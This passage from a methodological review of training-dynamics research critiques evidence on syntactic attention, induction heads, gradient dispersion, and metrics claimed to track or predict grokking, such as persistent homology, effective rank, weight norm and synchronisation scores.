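| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With suppression throughout training, neither the jump in the score nor the later rise in grammar accuracy was clearly visible. BLiMP accuracy ended seven points lower, at 0.67, which is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The penalty also raised the loss, but that alone doesn't account for the drop, because promotion raised the loss even more and left BLiMP accuracy unchanged. Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary for complex grammar, but they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of it.

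Promoting the structure did not improve grammatical ability by step 100,000. Together with the seed comparison, this suggests that a model needs some syntactic attention but does not benefit from extra. A researcher who had only the correlation across finished models would probably have dismissed a structure that matters during training.

The timing results strengthen the case. When the researchers suppressed syntactic attention for different periods, its onset shifted, and grammatical ability still emerged afterwards. They note that the penalty used to suppress it may have affected a closely related structure instead, so the conclusion applies to syntactic attention or something strongly associated with it.

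The intervention also had a side effect that depended on when it ended. With syntactic attention suppressed, the model began to learn a different strategy at around step 6,000. Lifting the penalty well before then allowed the usual jump, lifting it later permanently prevented the jump, and lifting it while the model was switching strategies produced the worst models on every measure. Trying several start and end points is therefore a useful check, because an intervention at a single moment could give a misleading result.

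Chen and colleagues also explain why disabling heads in a finished model is weaker evidence. A structure may form early in training and later become useless, yet be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still causes damage.

### Why language models become less humanlike

People tend to read a word more slowly the less predictable it is, so a language model's word probabilities help predict reading times. These predictions of reading time improve early in training, then level off or get worse even as the model gets better at predicting text. Earlier work placed the turning point after about 2 billion word-pieces of training. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, proposed that it instead coincides with the rapid formation of syntactic and induction heads.

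They first changed when the induction heads formed by training small models like GPT-2 with different batch sizes, and compared these with three Pythia models. The heads formed after about 2 billion word-pieces in Pythia but after only about 64 million in the small models they analysed most closely. In three of four collections of reading times, the fit peaked at about the time the heads formed. This is strong evidence against a fixed turning point at 2 billion word-pieces. It is weaker evidence that the heads are responsible, because a smaller batch means more weight updates for the same amount of text, and anything else that depends on the number of updates would shift too. The fit also began to decline in a one-layer model, which can't form induction heads, so the heads can't be necessary for the decline.

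Next, Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether particular heads cause the poorer fit. They disabled each head in turn and measured how the fit to reading times changed. If the specialised heads caused the poorer fit, disabling the most specialised ones should improve it the most. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion word-pieces, the strength of induction behaviour across the model's 48 heads correlated at 0.70 with the improvement in fit to one set of reading times.

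That was one of 200 such correlations, from five checkpoints of five models, four sets of reading times and two types of head. More than half the model checkpoints showed no significant correlation. The signs also differed between models. In the small models, disabling induction-like heads tended to worsen the fit and disabling syntactic heads tended to improve it, while Pythia generally showed the opposite. Aoyama and Wilcox report that no correlation remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, and judge that the results don't support the claim that specific heads are responsible.

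Their judgement is reasonable, but the Bonferroni claim is hard to reconcile with the reported figures. With 48 independent heads, a correlation of 0.70 has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ under the ordinary test, far below the 0.00025 that a correction for 200 tests requires. The conflicting signs are a better reason for doubt, since a general explanation should hold in both families of models. Disabling one head at a time can also miss an effect that several heads share.

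Finally, Aoyama and Wilcox suppressed the heads during training, using the penalty from Chen and colleagues for syntactic heads and a similar one for induction heads. Two-layer models with suppressed syntactic attention tended to fit reading times better at the end of training. Suppressing induction heads gave mixed results and worsened the fit to one set of reading times at both penalty strengths tested. In many cases the fit still declined. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that they may not have suppressed the whole transition. This is possible, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because incomplete suppression could explain any remaining decline.

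The penalty might instead have improved the fit merely by slowing learning, because after the turning point, models that predict text less well fit human reading better. Comparing penalised and ordinary models at the same loss would test this.

### Making gradients more alike in 240 branches

In their fine-tuning study, Li and colleagues found a correlation between gradient dispersion and the accuracy gap that partly survived detrending. To test the connection more directly, they ran interventions on artificial data. Each example combined features shared with other examples and private features that belonged to it alone. Raising the private share from 30% to 70% increased the final gap between training and validation accuracy from 18.5 to 52.7 percentage points.

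Two versions of the dispersion metric looked associated with the gap. The normalised version, the metric D described earlier, correlated positively with the gap in all 15 runs. The unnormalised version, U, also reflects how hard each example pushes. Its average increase during training grew along with the gap across settings, from 156 to 312 to 678 at private shares of 30%, 50% and 70%.

The intervention made the gradients of different examples more alike. For each selected weight, the researchers replaced the size |gᵢ| of example i's gradient by

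(1 − α)|gᵢ| + α·ā,

where ā is the average size over the batch, and kept the original sign. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 all the examples in a batch push equally hard on a given weight, though not always in the same direction. They started branches from five points in training, for each of four batch sizes and three private shares. At each starting point, four branches with doses α of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 began from the same weights and received the same data for 150 updates. This makes 240 branches, and 60 comparisons between the full dose and no dose.

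Branching controls for much more than a new seed does, because the branches have identical histories up to the intervention. The full dose changed the gap by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Training accuracy when the intervention began | Median change in the gap | Conditions (of 12) in which higher doses tended to give a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −0.53 | 6 |
| 50% | −3.65 | 7 |
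| 75% | −7.30 | 9 |
| 87.5% | −11.79 | 11 |
| 93.75% | −4.91 | 10 |

The results broadly match Li and colleagues' account of fine-tuning, which predicts little effect early on and a larger one later.

The intervention also separated the two versions of the metric. At full dose, U ended higher than in the matching control branch in 56 of the 60 comparisons, with a median ratio of 23.9. D ended lower in 51 of 60, with a median ratio of 0.67, moving in the same direction as the gap. U probably increased because the full-dose branches fitted the training data more slowly. An example's gradient shrinks as the model fits it, so slower fitting kept the gradients large. U can therefore increase greatly while the gap shrinks, so it is neither a reliable marker of the gap nor its cause.

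D passed a test that U failed, but the researchers did not set D directly. They altered the gradients used for the updates and later measured D on the model's unaltered gradients. D and the gap may both have fallen because the model had made less progress on the training data.

The 60 comparisons are also less independent than they look, because they all come from the first of the study's five replicate runs and two of the starting points were the same checkpoint. Li and colleagues repeated one combination of batch size and starting point in the other four runs. At full dose, the gap shrank in all five runs, by 4.46 points on average. At the two lower doses, the average changes were −0.17 and −0.94 points, no larger than the variation between runs, so nearly all the evidence comes from the full dose.

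In those five runs, the full dose lowered training accuracy by 5.44 points and validation accuracy by 0.99. The gap therefore shrank mainly because the model did worse on its training data, not because it did better on new data. Li and colleagues expect this drop if the model's late gains on that data rely on private features. But the gap normally widens as fitting progresses, so almost anything that slows late training could also narrow it. Running more branches with a learning rate low enough to give the same training accuracy would show whether making the gradients alike has any effect beyond slowing training.

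## Testing metrics said to move with grokking

Grokking is a hard case for every control described so far. Each run contains one transition, so even hundreds of checkpoints provide only one observation of it, and any two metrics that change in the same stretch of training will correlate. Detrending leaves the jump in place, and differencing concentrates it in a few intervals. A narrow window around the transition excludes the drift on either side but keeps everything else that happens during it, including, in most setups, the shrinking of the weights.

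### Weight norm as a common driver

At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* uses η = 0.003 and λ = 0.1. With these settings, decay alone would halve the weights about every 2,300 steps in a run of 60,000. The training loss counteracts the decay where large weights help keep the loss low. Large weights matter less for this once the network replaces memorised examples with a general rule, so the weights can shrink at the same time as test accuracy rises.

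Smaller weights usually mean smaller activations, and many interpretability metrics grow in proportion to the size of the activations. Any sum of distances between activation vectors does, for example. Such a metric M is the product of an overall scale s and a part m that depends only on shape, so its change between checkpoints is

Δ ln M = Δ ln s + Δ ln m.

Differencing removes a steady decline in s, but not a burst of shrinkage that coincides with the rise in accuracy. Suppose that changes in shape are unrelated to changes in accuracy or scale, while changes in scale correlate with changes in accuracy at −0.9 and have twice the standard deviation of changes in shape. Changes in M then correlate with changes in accuracy at −0.9 × 2/√5, or about −0.80, even though the shape of the representation is unrelated to accuracy.

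A scale-free metric keeps the same value when every activation is multiplied by the same number. Dividing M by a typical distance between the same activation vectors makes it scale-free. Effective rank is already scale-free because it uses only each direction's share of the variance.

Weight decay can still move a scale-free metric. Activations that vary equally along two directions have an effective rank of 2. If the training loss maintains the spread along one direction while weight decay shrinks the spread along the other to a tenth, the effective rank falls to about 1.06, and rescaling all the activations would not restore it.

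Majhi found such an effect in 48 pairs of image classifiers that differed only in whether training used weight decay. In the deepest stage, weight decay significantly reduced a scale-free measure of overlap between the representations of different classes in 1,743 of 2,160 comparisons. But weight decay slightly increased the overlap relative to random groupings of the same points for 32 of the 45 pairs of classes. It had made the whole representation more compact without pulling the classes apart, and test accuracy still rose by 3.3 percentage points. Comparing real groups with random ones is therefore a stricter control than dividing by a length.

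### Removing scale from a measure of class overlap

Majhi also tested the overlap metric on grokking, using a two-layer transformer trained on 40% of the equations for addition modulo 97. Three runs, each with a different seed, used a weight decay of 1.0. Majhi compared neighbouring checkpoints, 100 steps apart, across the grokking transition.

To compute the metric, Majhi sorts the network's representations into classes and surrounds every point with a ball of radius r. The balls of two classes overlap in some region, whose Euler characteristic χ(r) is, in two dimensions, the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. The raw metric adds up its absolute value over all radii,

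M = ∫ |χ(r)| dr.

Doubling every activation doubles the radius at which each piece or hole appears, and so doubles M. The scale-free version divides M by the largest radius in the calculation, which is half the median distance between the points.

Differencing had removed any steady trend, but changes in the raw metric still correlated with changes in validation accuracy at −0.80. Majhi traced this correlation to weight decay shrinking the features during the transition, though it could be mistaken for strong evidence that classes separate as the network generalises. With the scale-free metric, the correlation fell to −0.33, which reduced the variance shared by the two series from 64% to 11%.

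The remaining correlation has a p-value of 0.03 over 42 intervals, pooled from the three seeds. This p-value assumes that the intervals are independent, but Majhi notes that they are autocorrelated. If the changes in each series had an autocorrelation of only 0.3, the effective sample size would fall from 42 to 35 and the p-value would rise above 0.05. The coefficients for the separate seeds were −0.57, −0.34 and −0.43. With about 14 intervals per run, only the first would be significant on its own, and the coefficients from three unrelated runs would all have the same sign by chance one time in four.

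Majhi also shuffled the class groupings, and the correlation became positive, at 0.42 to 0.45. A change that affected the whole cloud uniformly should affect real and random groups alike, so the negative sign seems specific to the real classes. But the shuffled result also means zero is the wrong baseline. Something about the transition changes the scale-free metric even in random groups, where its correlation with accuracy is stronger than the −0.33 being tested. Comparing the real coefficient with those from at least 19 random groupings would make this a proper permutation test.

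The correlation was not significant at any lag either. Majhi put the result in an appendix and declined to call it a finding because the correlation was too weak, although it had the expected sign. This caution is justified because the evidence comes from three transitions.

### Loops in the representation

Persistent homology is another way to describe the shape of a cloud of points. It connects all points closer together than some threshold, then gradually raises the threshold. As it rises, separate pieces merge, and loops appear and later fill in. A loop's persistence is the threshold at which it fills in minus the threshold at which it appears, so a large value means a prominent loop. Loops are worth looking for in modular arithmetic because the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed represents numbers as rotations around a circle.

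*Topological Signatures of Grokking* applies this method to transformers and simpler feedforward networks trained on modular addition, with five seeds for each setting. The researchers centred and normalised each cloud before measuring it, so uniform shrinking of the activations can't explain their results.

The persistence metrics had strong rank correlations with test accuracy, reaching −0.91 in the transformers for the total persistence of separate pieces and 0.81 for the most persistent loop. But steady drift could produce coefficients of about this size. With modulus 197 and 30% of the equations in the training set, the transformers generalised around steps 15,000 to 20,000, about a quarter to a third of the way through the run. If accuracy were a step function that jumped at that point, any metric that only rose or only fell would have a Spearman coefficient with it of between 0.75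 and 0.82 in absolute value. In ordinary transformer runs, three of the four persistence metrics for the embedding had coefficients of 0.75 to 0.78.

The two strongest coefficients come from runs in which the researchers had permuted 10% and 5% of the training labels. Grokking probably came later in these runs, which would put the jump nearer the middle of training, where a metric that only drifts could reach a coefficient of 0.87.

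The curves themselves are much better evidence than any of the correlation coefficients. In the transformers, the persistence of the most prominent loop stayed near 0.08 throughout the plateau, rose sharply during the transition and settled at 0.20 to 0.25. Training on only 20% of the equations moved generalisation to around steps 35,000 to 45,000, and the rise in persistence moved with it. A metric that drifted at its own pace would not have followed the change in generalisation. This is the shifted-timing design from the previous section.

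The total persistence of all loops correlated positively with accuracy in each layer of the ordinary transformer runs, although results varied widely between seeds in some settings. In the feedforward networks, the correlation was negative. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with no obvious circular structure, loop persistence grew gradually, without a sharp transition. The evidence is therefore strongest for the most prominent loop in modular arithmetic, where the circular method predicts a loop.

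### The same kind of metric without rescaling

*A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studies loop persistence mainly in networks trained on partly incorrect labels, but it also includes 12 grokking runs. Each run trained a two-layer transformer on addition or multiplication modulo 97 or 113, with three seeds for each combination. Average total persistence was lower after the transition than on the plateau in 10 of the 12 runs, and the mean change across all 12 was a decrease of 35.2.

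This analysis gives one number per run, so it doesn't treat checkpoints as replicates. A signed-rank test on the 12 published differences gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the decrease is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers used raw activations here, and any metric that shrinks with the weights would also have fallen. A metric that drifts downwards during training would have fallen too, because the plateau comes before the transition in every run. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the pattern under scale normalisation, and that the pattern doesn't establish a causal role.

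The direction of the change also differs from the transformer results in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, where total loop persistence in the hidden layers rose with accuracy. A change in activation scale could explain the difference. For example, if normalised persistence rises by half while the activations shrink to half their size, raw persistence falls by a quarter. The two studies also measure different networks and different numbers of points, so the direct way to test the effect of scale would be to recompute the 12 runs with normalised activations.

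Elsewhere in the same study, Sun and colleagues show how much of a topological metric can be scale. They fitted a line predicting the proportion of wrong labels from one metric at a time, at epoch 10 of training, in five combinations of dataset and network. The average shares of variance explained were:

| Metric | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Mean size of the activations | 0.936 |
| Raw loop persistence | 0.908 |
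| Loop persistence after scaling every vector to length 1 | 0.606 |

The average length of the activation vectors did slightly better than persistent homology, and normalisation removed a third of what persistence could explain. These results favour using vector length if the only goal is to estimate how many labels are wrong. The 0.606 is the relevant figure for judging whether noisy labels change the shape of the representation.

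Majhi found a similar contrast across 96 fully trained image classifiers. Raw overlap features predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.94, while overlap relative to random groupings reached only 0.34. Scale can help predict performance, so removing it is useful for isolating shape but does not generally improve the metric.

Scale can hide an association as well as create one. On CIFAR-10N, a set of images with labelling errors made by people, normalising persistence raised its rank correlation with the error rate from 0.30 to 0.94. The choice of normalisation matters too. On MNIST, Sun and colleagues looked for a point at which persistence in networks trained on noisy labels permanently overtook that in networks trained on clean ones. They found one at epoch 30 with raw distances and with two scale-free versions, but not with two others. A researcher should therefore choose the normalisation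 before seeing the results, or report several.

They also describe a check for pure rescaling. If only the scale changes, the total persistence of loops and the total persistence of separate pieces change by the same factor, so a log-log plot of one against the other has a slope of 1. Across noise levels on CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.58 for a convolutional network, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.05, and 1.03 for a vision transformer, which is close to what rescaling alone would produce. This check could be run on existing grokking checkpoints without further training.

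### Controls that never grok

Majhi's control run for grokking had no weight decay and did not generalise, and its overlap metric did not correlate with accuracy. Both of the previous section's cautions about control runs apply, because accuracy stayed flat and turning off weight decay also removed the shrinkage that produced the −0.80 correlation.

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* keeps weight decay the same and instead permutes some of the training labels. The transformers still grokked with up to 10% of labels permuted. With 20% or more, they fitted the training data but did not generalise within 60,000 steps. At 20%, the average correlations between persistence and test accuracy were between −0.20 and 0.10. The researchers conclude that the topological changes accompany generalisation, not just long training or a falling loss.

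The vanishing correlations support that conclusion only weakly, because accuracy stayed low in these runs too. The persistence curves support it better. As the researchers permuted more labels, the prominent loop weakened and then failed to form, even though training lasted just as long and weight decay was just as strong, so neither long training nor weight decay can be sufficient to produce the loop.

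The weight norm remains a possible explanation. A network that has to memorise arbitrary labels probably needs larger weights than one that finds a rule, so its norm may fall less even under the same weight decay. Normalising the clouds removes the direct effect of scale, but it doesn't correct for weight decay shrinking some directions more than others. The researcher could plot the weight norm for both groups and, if it differs, adjust the decay in the control runs until the norms match, then compare the loops again.

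The correlation changed more gradually in the feedforward networks. In their last hidden layer, the total persistence of separate pieces correlated with accuracy at −0.80 with 20% of the labels permuted and at −0.72 with 50%. The correlation vanished, at 0.11, only when the researchers permuted every label. They take this as a sign that these networks generalised partially, so the metric may track how much a network has generalised and not only whether it has grokked.

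### Metrics that keep changing after accuracy has risen

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* also reports that, in the transformers that grokked, changes in accuracy came about 1,000 steps before the corresponding changes in persistence. The researchers suggest that the network first finds a working solution and then reorganises its representation.

If so, the loop as this metric measures it can't be what first makes the network generalise. But the lag is only two checkpoints, or 1,000 steps, and a single process could also produce it. Accuracy stops rising once the network gives the correct answer the highest probability on every test example, even if the representation keeps improving. Suppose a single process takes 4,000 steps, persistence grows in proportion to it, and accuracy rises from chance to 100% between 10% and 40% of the way through. Accuracy would then be halfway through its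 rise 1,000 steps before persistence was. Repeating the analysis with test loss, which keeps falling after accuracy reaches 100%, would help to separate the two explanations. The lag was close to zero in the feedforward networks, so a two-stage process is not a general feature of grokking.

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* reports much longer delays for the effective rank of the embedding. In its feedforward networks, the rank settled about 17,000 to 18,000 steps after grokking, roughly as long as the networks had taken to grok. The exact figure depends on how close the rank must be to its final value to count as settled, which is why the minimum given earlier was a more cautious 10,000 steps. The audit's author, Truong Xuan Khanh, warns against comparing this delay directly with the 1,000 steps for persistence, because the tasks, networks and definitions of delay all differ.

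The value of a metric at the moment of grokking can be temporary. In networks with ordinary weight decay, the median effective rank fell from 37 at the transition to 18 after long training on modular addition, and from 35 to 18 on multiplication. On parity, the task of deciding whether a count is odd or even, it fell from 23 to 3. Two other measures of rank behaved similarly on addition. The difference was much smaller in a transformer trained to convergence, where the typical rank at grokking was about 1.3 times its final value.

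The hazard is real, but the audit identifies no published study that reached a wrong conclusion this way, so its effect on the literature is unknown. It matters most for comparisons between runs. If one setting makes the rank settle sooner after grokking, measuring rank at the transition will make that setting's solution look simpler, even if both settings end up at the same rank.

The audit also shows how small samples can mislead. With only four or five weight-norm settings per task, the rank seemed to settle later at larger norms, with rank correlations between norm and settling time of 0.95 on addition and 0.40 on multiplication. With nine settings for addition and seven for multiplication, the correlations fell to 0.29 and 0.18, and the author withdrew the interpretation.

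### Breaking the link with weight norm

The local learning coefficient has a stronger theoretical basis than most metrics, but it faces the same problem. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, and measures the complexity of a solution. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the expected error on new data is approximately the coefficient divided by n. Networks trained by gradient descent are not Bayesian learners, so this result does not directly apply to them. Even so, in a small grokking network the estimated coefficient closely follows test loss, although the estimate uses only training data.

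In nearly the same setup, the weight norm, a cruder metric, follows a curve very similar to the coefficient's. There is no general theoretical reason for the two to agree, and in transformers trained to do linear regression from examples in their input, the coefficient falls during some late stages while the norm rises. A plausible reason they agree in modular addition is that the simpler solution happens to have smaller weights. Training on such a small task also involves so little variety that many different metrics could follow the same curve. Ordinary grokking runs therefore can't show that the coefficient provides information beyond the weight norm.

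*At-Grok Is Not Converged* holds the total weight norm constant throughout training, which makes it possible to separate other metrics from the norm. The feedforward networks still grokked, and in the fastest ones the effective rank fell from about 50 at the transition to about 7. The rank can therefore fall without a fall in the total norm. A low rank isn't necessary for good performance either, since the network whose rank stayed near 42 still reached about 99% test accuracy. Estimating the local learning coefficient in runs like these would be a much harder test of that metric than measuring it in another ordinary run.

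The correlation between norm and rank also depends on the architecture. With free weight decay, it was −0.80 after grokking in a transformer with LayerNorm and 0.70 in one without it. Two researchers who each studied only one of these networks could have reached opposite conclusions about whether smaller weights go with a lower rank.

The author used this correlation in a test with thresholds he had fixed in advance. LayerNorm delays much of the fall in rank until after grokking, and he suspected that it does so by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. If so, in a transformer that only rescales its embeddings, less than 40% of the fall in rank should come before grokking, and norm and rank should correlate below −0.30 afterwards. The correlation was −0.56, as predicted, but 90% of the fall came before grokking, so he rejected the explanation. The correlation alone would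 have seemed to confirm it. These experiments provide limited evidence because they used few seeds and comparatively short runs.

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on part of MNIST without weight decay. The network still grokked, even though its weight norm increased. If a metric correlates with accuracy only because both follow a shrinking norm, that correlation should disappear here, or at least change sign.

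### When test accuracy collapses again

Prakash and Martin then kept training for up to 10 million steps. Test accuracy started to rise after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about a million, and later fell to around 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They found a similar collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition.

A collapse like this breaks the shared trend without any intervention. Suppose a metric rises steadily throughout a run and accuracy jumps a third of the way through. The two correlate at 0.82 if accuracy stays high, but at zero if it drops back to its old level two-thirds of the way through. Following accuracy both up and down is therefore a harder test for a metric than following a single rise, although each run still contains only two events.

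Several established metrics failed this test. Prakash and Martin report that the weight norm, activation sparsity, weight entropy and an estimate of circuit complexity all followed the earlier phases but didn't reveal the collapse. They recommend two metrics from WeightWatcher, a software tool that Martin develops, so an independent comparison would be useful.

One of these, α, describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues tail off in a layer's weight correlation matrix. Averaged over two layers of the MNIST network, it was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at the peak of test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. It fell throughout, so it would correlate negatively with accuracy during the rise and positively during the collapse. The case for α therefore rests on the theory that a layer overfits when α is below 2, not on its correlation with accuracy. But in the modular-addition network, α rose above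 2 during the collapse. Prakash and Martin attribute this to the eigenvalues fitting the assumed curve poorly, but the reversal makes α hard to use without already knowing what happened to accuracy.

Their main signal is the number of "correlation traps". To find them, they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and look for eigenvalues far above the range that random matrix theory predicts. Traps became numerous during the collapse in both networks, which is stronger evidence than α. In the MNIST network, adding weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the loss of accuracy.

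That last result is compatible with traps causing the collapse, but weight decay may also affect traps and collapse separately. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but discards their arrangement, so a trap can come from a few exceptionally large weights, which weight decay shrinks directly. Removing the large weights from a collapsed network, or capping them during training without otherwise changing the decay, would test more directly whether traps cause the collapse.

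| Study and metric | Raw association | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majhi: class overlap | Changes correlate with accuracy changes at −0.80 | Scale-free version of the metric | −0.33, with p = 0.03 before allowing for autocorrelation |
| *Topological Signatures of Grokking*: loops and separate pieces | Rank correlations down to −0.91 and up to 0.81 | Normalised clouds, smaller training sets, permuted labels | In transformers, a prominent loop that forms when the network generalises; a role for the weight norm is still possible |
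| Sun and colleagues: total loop persistence | Falls in 10 of 12 grokking runs | No scale control in these runs | Unknown |
| Local learning coefficient on modular addition | Closely follows test loss | Comparison with the plain weight norm | No clear advantage over the norm in this setup |
| *At-Grok Is Not Converged*: effective rank | Falls in networks that grok | Constant weight norm and longer training | The rank still falls, but settles at least 10,000 steps after accuracy rises |
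| Prakash and Martin: weight norm and three other metrics | Follow the phases up to grokking | Training until test accuracy collapses | None of the four identifies the collapse; correlation traps do in both networks |

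## Testing metrics said to predict grokking

A metric that closely follows test accuracy can't forecast grokking unless it changes before accuracy does. Researchers usually support claims of early warning with a lead time, the number of training steps by which the signal precedes grokking. Calculating it requires one rule for when the signal begins and another for when grokking begins. For example, if a metric first passes its threshold at step 6,000 and test accuracy first reaches 95% at step 10,000, the lead time is 4,000 steps.

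### How drift produces a lead

A metric that drifts upward throughout training will cross any threshold within its range, and it will cross a low one early. Suppose a metric rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 12,000 steps, and the network groks at step 10,000 for unrelated reasons. With a threshold of 0.2, the metric crosses at step 2,400, which is 7,600 steps before grokking. It would also cross any other threshold below 0.83 before grokking.

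If the drift varies from run to run, the crossing could come at almost any time. If it is equally likely at each of the 12,000 steps, it precedes grokking in 83% of runs, or about 17 of 20, by an average of 5,000 steps.

A signal that comes before grokking in 16 of 20 runs is therefore unremarkable. With the correct baseline of 83%, an unrelated signal would come first in at least 16 runs 77% of the time. A sign test gives p = 0.012, but it assumes that an unrelated signal is equally likely to come before or after grokking. Even a signal that comes first in every run of a smaller study may be unrelated. Coming first in nine of nine runs gives p = 0.004 against a baseline of 50%, but with a baseline of 83%, an unrelated signal would do so 19% of the time.

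The baseline also depends on when training stops. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* describes stopping runs 1,000 steps after they reach 99% validation accuracy. In the example, stopping 1,000 steps after grokking would raise the baseline from 83% to 91%, because the signal would have little time to appear after grokking.

Noise can produce early crossings too. If a stable metric has an independent 1% chance of exceeding its threshold at each checkpoint, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 checkpoints. Requiring the metric to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints removes nearly all of these false crossings. This doesn't help against drift, since a drifting metric stays above the threshold once it has crossed.

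The times in individual runs are more informative than the number of leads. Let S be the step at which the signal begins and G the step at which the network groks, so that the lead is

L = G − S.

The lead time L is G − S, where S is the step at which the signal appears and G is the step at which the network groks. Across runs, a regression of L on G has a slope near 0 if the signal comes a fixed time before grokking, because L is then the same in every run. The slope is near 1 if the signal is unrelated to grokking, because each step of delay in grokking then adds about one step to L. Since L is computed from G, the two can correlate strongly even when the signal doesn't predict grokking. If S and G are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between L and G is 0.71.

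### Synchronised neurons in modular arithmetic

Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, proposed a signal based on the circular method that networks use for modular addition. For each possible sum, the analysis averages every neuron's activation over all the inputs with that sum. It then breaks each neuron's profile into waves and records the strongest frequency. If m is the share of neurons with the most common frequency and c is the share expected by chance, the synchronisation score is

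(m − c) / (1 − c).

It is 0 if the neurons are spread evenly over the frequencies and 1 if they all have the same one.

In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Sivasankar defined the start of the signal as the point when the score reached 0.80, and the start of grokking as the point when validation accuracy reached 95%. The signal preceded grokking in all nine addition runs, by 500 to 3,000 steps (1,722 on average). Sivasankar called the signal the earliest available predictor of the circuit and presented synchronisation as a cause of grokking.

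The published times give little evidence that the signal predicts grokking. Across the nine runs, the signal step and the grokking step have a correlation of 0.10, and the regression of lead on grokking time has a slope of 0.92, close to what an unrelated signal would give. In the five runs that used the same modulus and differed only in their seed, the correlation is −0.54, so runs that synchronised later tended to grok earlier. Nine runs are too few to rule out a real relationship, but the fact that the signal came before grokking in all nine is no reason to assume one.

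The signal's lead over grokking was also uncertain within a single run. For one seed, the signal started at step 1,500 in the main results but at step 2,500 in a comparison of architectures. In a third experiment, the score was already 0.84 at the step 1,000 checkpoint. This run grokked at step 4,000, so the lead could be 2,500, 1,500 or 3,000 steps.

A comparison with another progress measure had a similar weakness. Sivasankar computed the network's loss using only its seven main frequencies and found that, in all nine runs, the synchronisation signal came before this loss fell below 0.5 nats. At a loss of 0.5 nats, the network typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 61%, so it is probably close to generalising already. The other measure therefore had little chance of giving an early signal, though a higher threshold would have made its signal come earlier.

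The first version included a permutation test that could not detect anything. The test shuffled the strongest frequencies among the neurons, which leaves the number of neurons at each frequency unchanged, so every shuffle gives the same score, apart from rounding error.

Sivasankar later withdrew the claims in a revised version, which reports that the network memorises its training set before the neurons synchronise, and that synchronisation predicts grokking time poorly. The causal claim was based on an experiment that increased weight decay after synchronisation. In one run, tripling weight decay cut the remaining time to grokking from 3,000 steps to 1,000. This is evidence that weight decay affects when grokking happens, but the experiment never changed synchronisation itself.

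### One profile read in three orders

The revised version includes a better controlled test, using modular multiplication. The first version had found that the signal came 10,000 steps after grokking on this task, and took that as evidence that early synchronisation was specific to addition. But it had averaged activations over inputs with the same sum, although the answer is a product. The revision averages over inputs with the same product and looks for synchronised waves with the answers listed in three ways:

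- Discrete-log order lists the answers as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so in this order a multiplication network can use the same kind of waves as an addition network.
- Natural order is 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- Random order is an arbitrary arrangement, and the test uses 20 of them.

All the readings come from the same activations at the same checkpoints, so general drift in the network affects all of them. But they start at different levels. Among 200 untrained networks with modulus 97, the 95th percentile of the score was 0.24 in discrete-log order and about 0.05 in the other two. The discrete-log reading would start closer to a shared threshold, so Sivasankar set each reading's threshold at its own 95th percentile plus a fixed rise.

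These are the results for a rise of 0.10, with 20 runs for each modulus. Each cell gives the number of runs in which the discrete-log reading crossed first, then the number in which it crossed later, leaving out ties:

| Modulus | Crossing rule | Against natural order | Against random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | First crossing | 16–4 | 18–0 |
| 59 | Held for 500 steps | 20–0 | 20–0 |
| 97 | First crossing | 19–0 | 19–0 |
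| 97 | Held for 500 steps | 20–0 | 20–0 |
| 113 | First crossing | 16–2 | 18–0 |
| 113 | Held for 500 steps | 17–1 | 17–1 |

The weakest result, 16–4, has a sign-test p-value of 0.012. A 50% baseline is much more reasonable here than in a comparison with grokking, because the test compares two readings of the same network, and their thresholds are similarly strict.

The study also used rises of up to 0.35, but these make the comparison less fair because a layer organised around a single frequency scores only about 0.35 to 0.40 in the wrong orders, compared with 1 in the correct order. At modulus 97, a rise of 0.20 puts the threshold at about two-thirds of the maximum score in the natural order, but at less than half of the maximum in the discrete-log order. With a rise of 0.10, the two thresholds are about equally hard to reach.

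The multiplication results are good evidence that the signal detects structure specific to the task. But they compare the readings with one another, so they don't show that the signal predicts grokking. The correct reading also doesn't always have a clear advantage. Sivasankar ran a similar test on other groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining them. For D16, a group of rotations and reflections, the theoretically correct reading was not significantly ahead of the others at any setting.

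In an unpublished draft, the result of a control depended heavily on its threshold. The control read the profile in random order and counted each neuron's five strongest frequencies. When the task was adding pairs of numbers modulo 5, the control crossed a threshold of 0.80 before grokking in only 1 of 20 runs. The draft presented this as a sign that random order removed the signal. With a threshold of 0.50, the same as for the main measure, the control crossed it before grokking in 19 of 20 runs.

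### Curvature of the loss landscape

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the current weights, one copy of the network takes a step on batch A and then on batch B, while another takes them in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the product of the step lengths:

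D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖).

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the final weights, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches. If the gradients don't change as the weights move, the order makes no difference and D is 0. Curvature in the loss landscape makes D larger.

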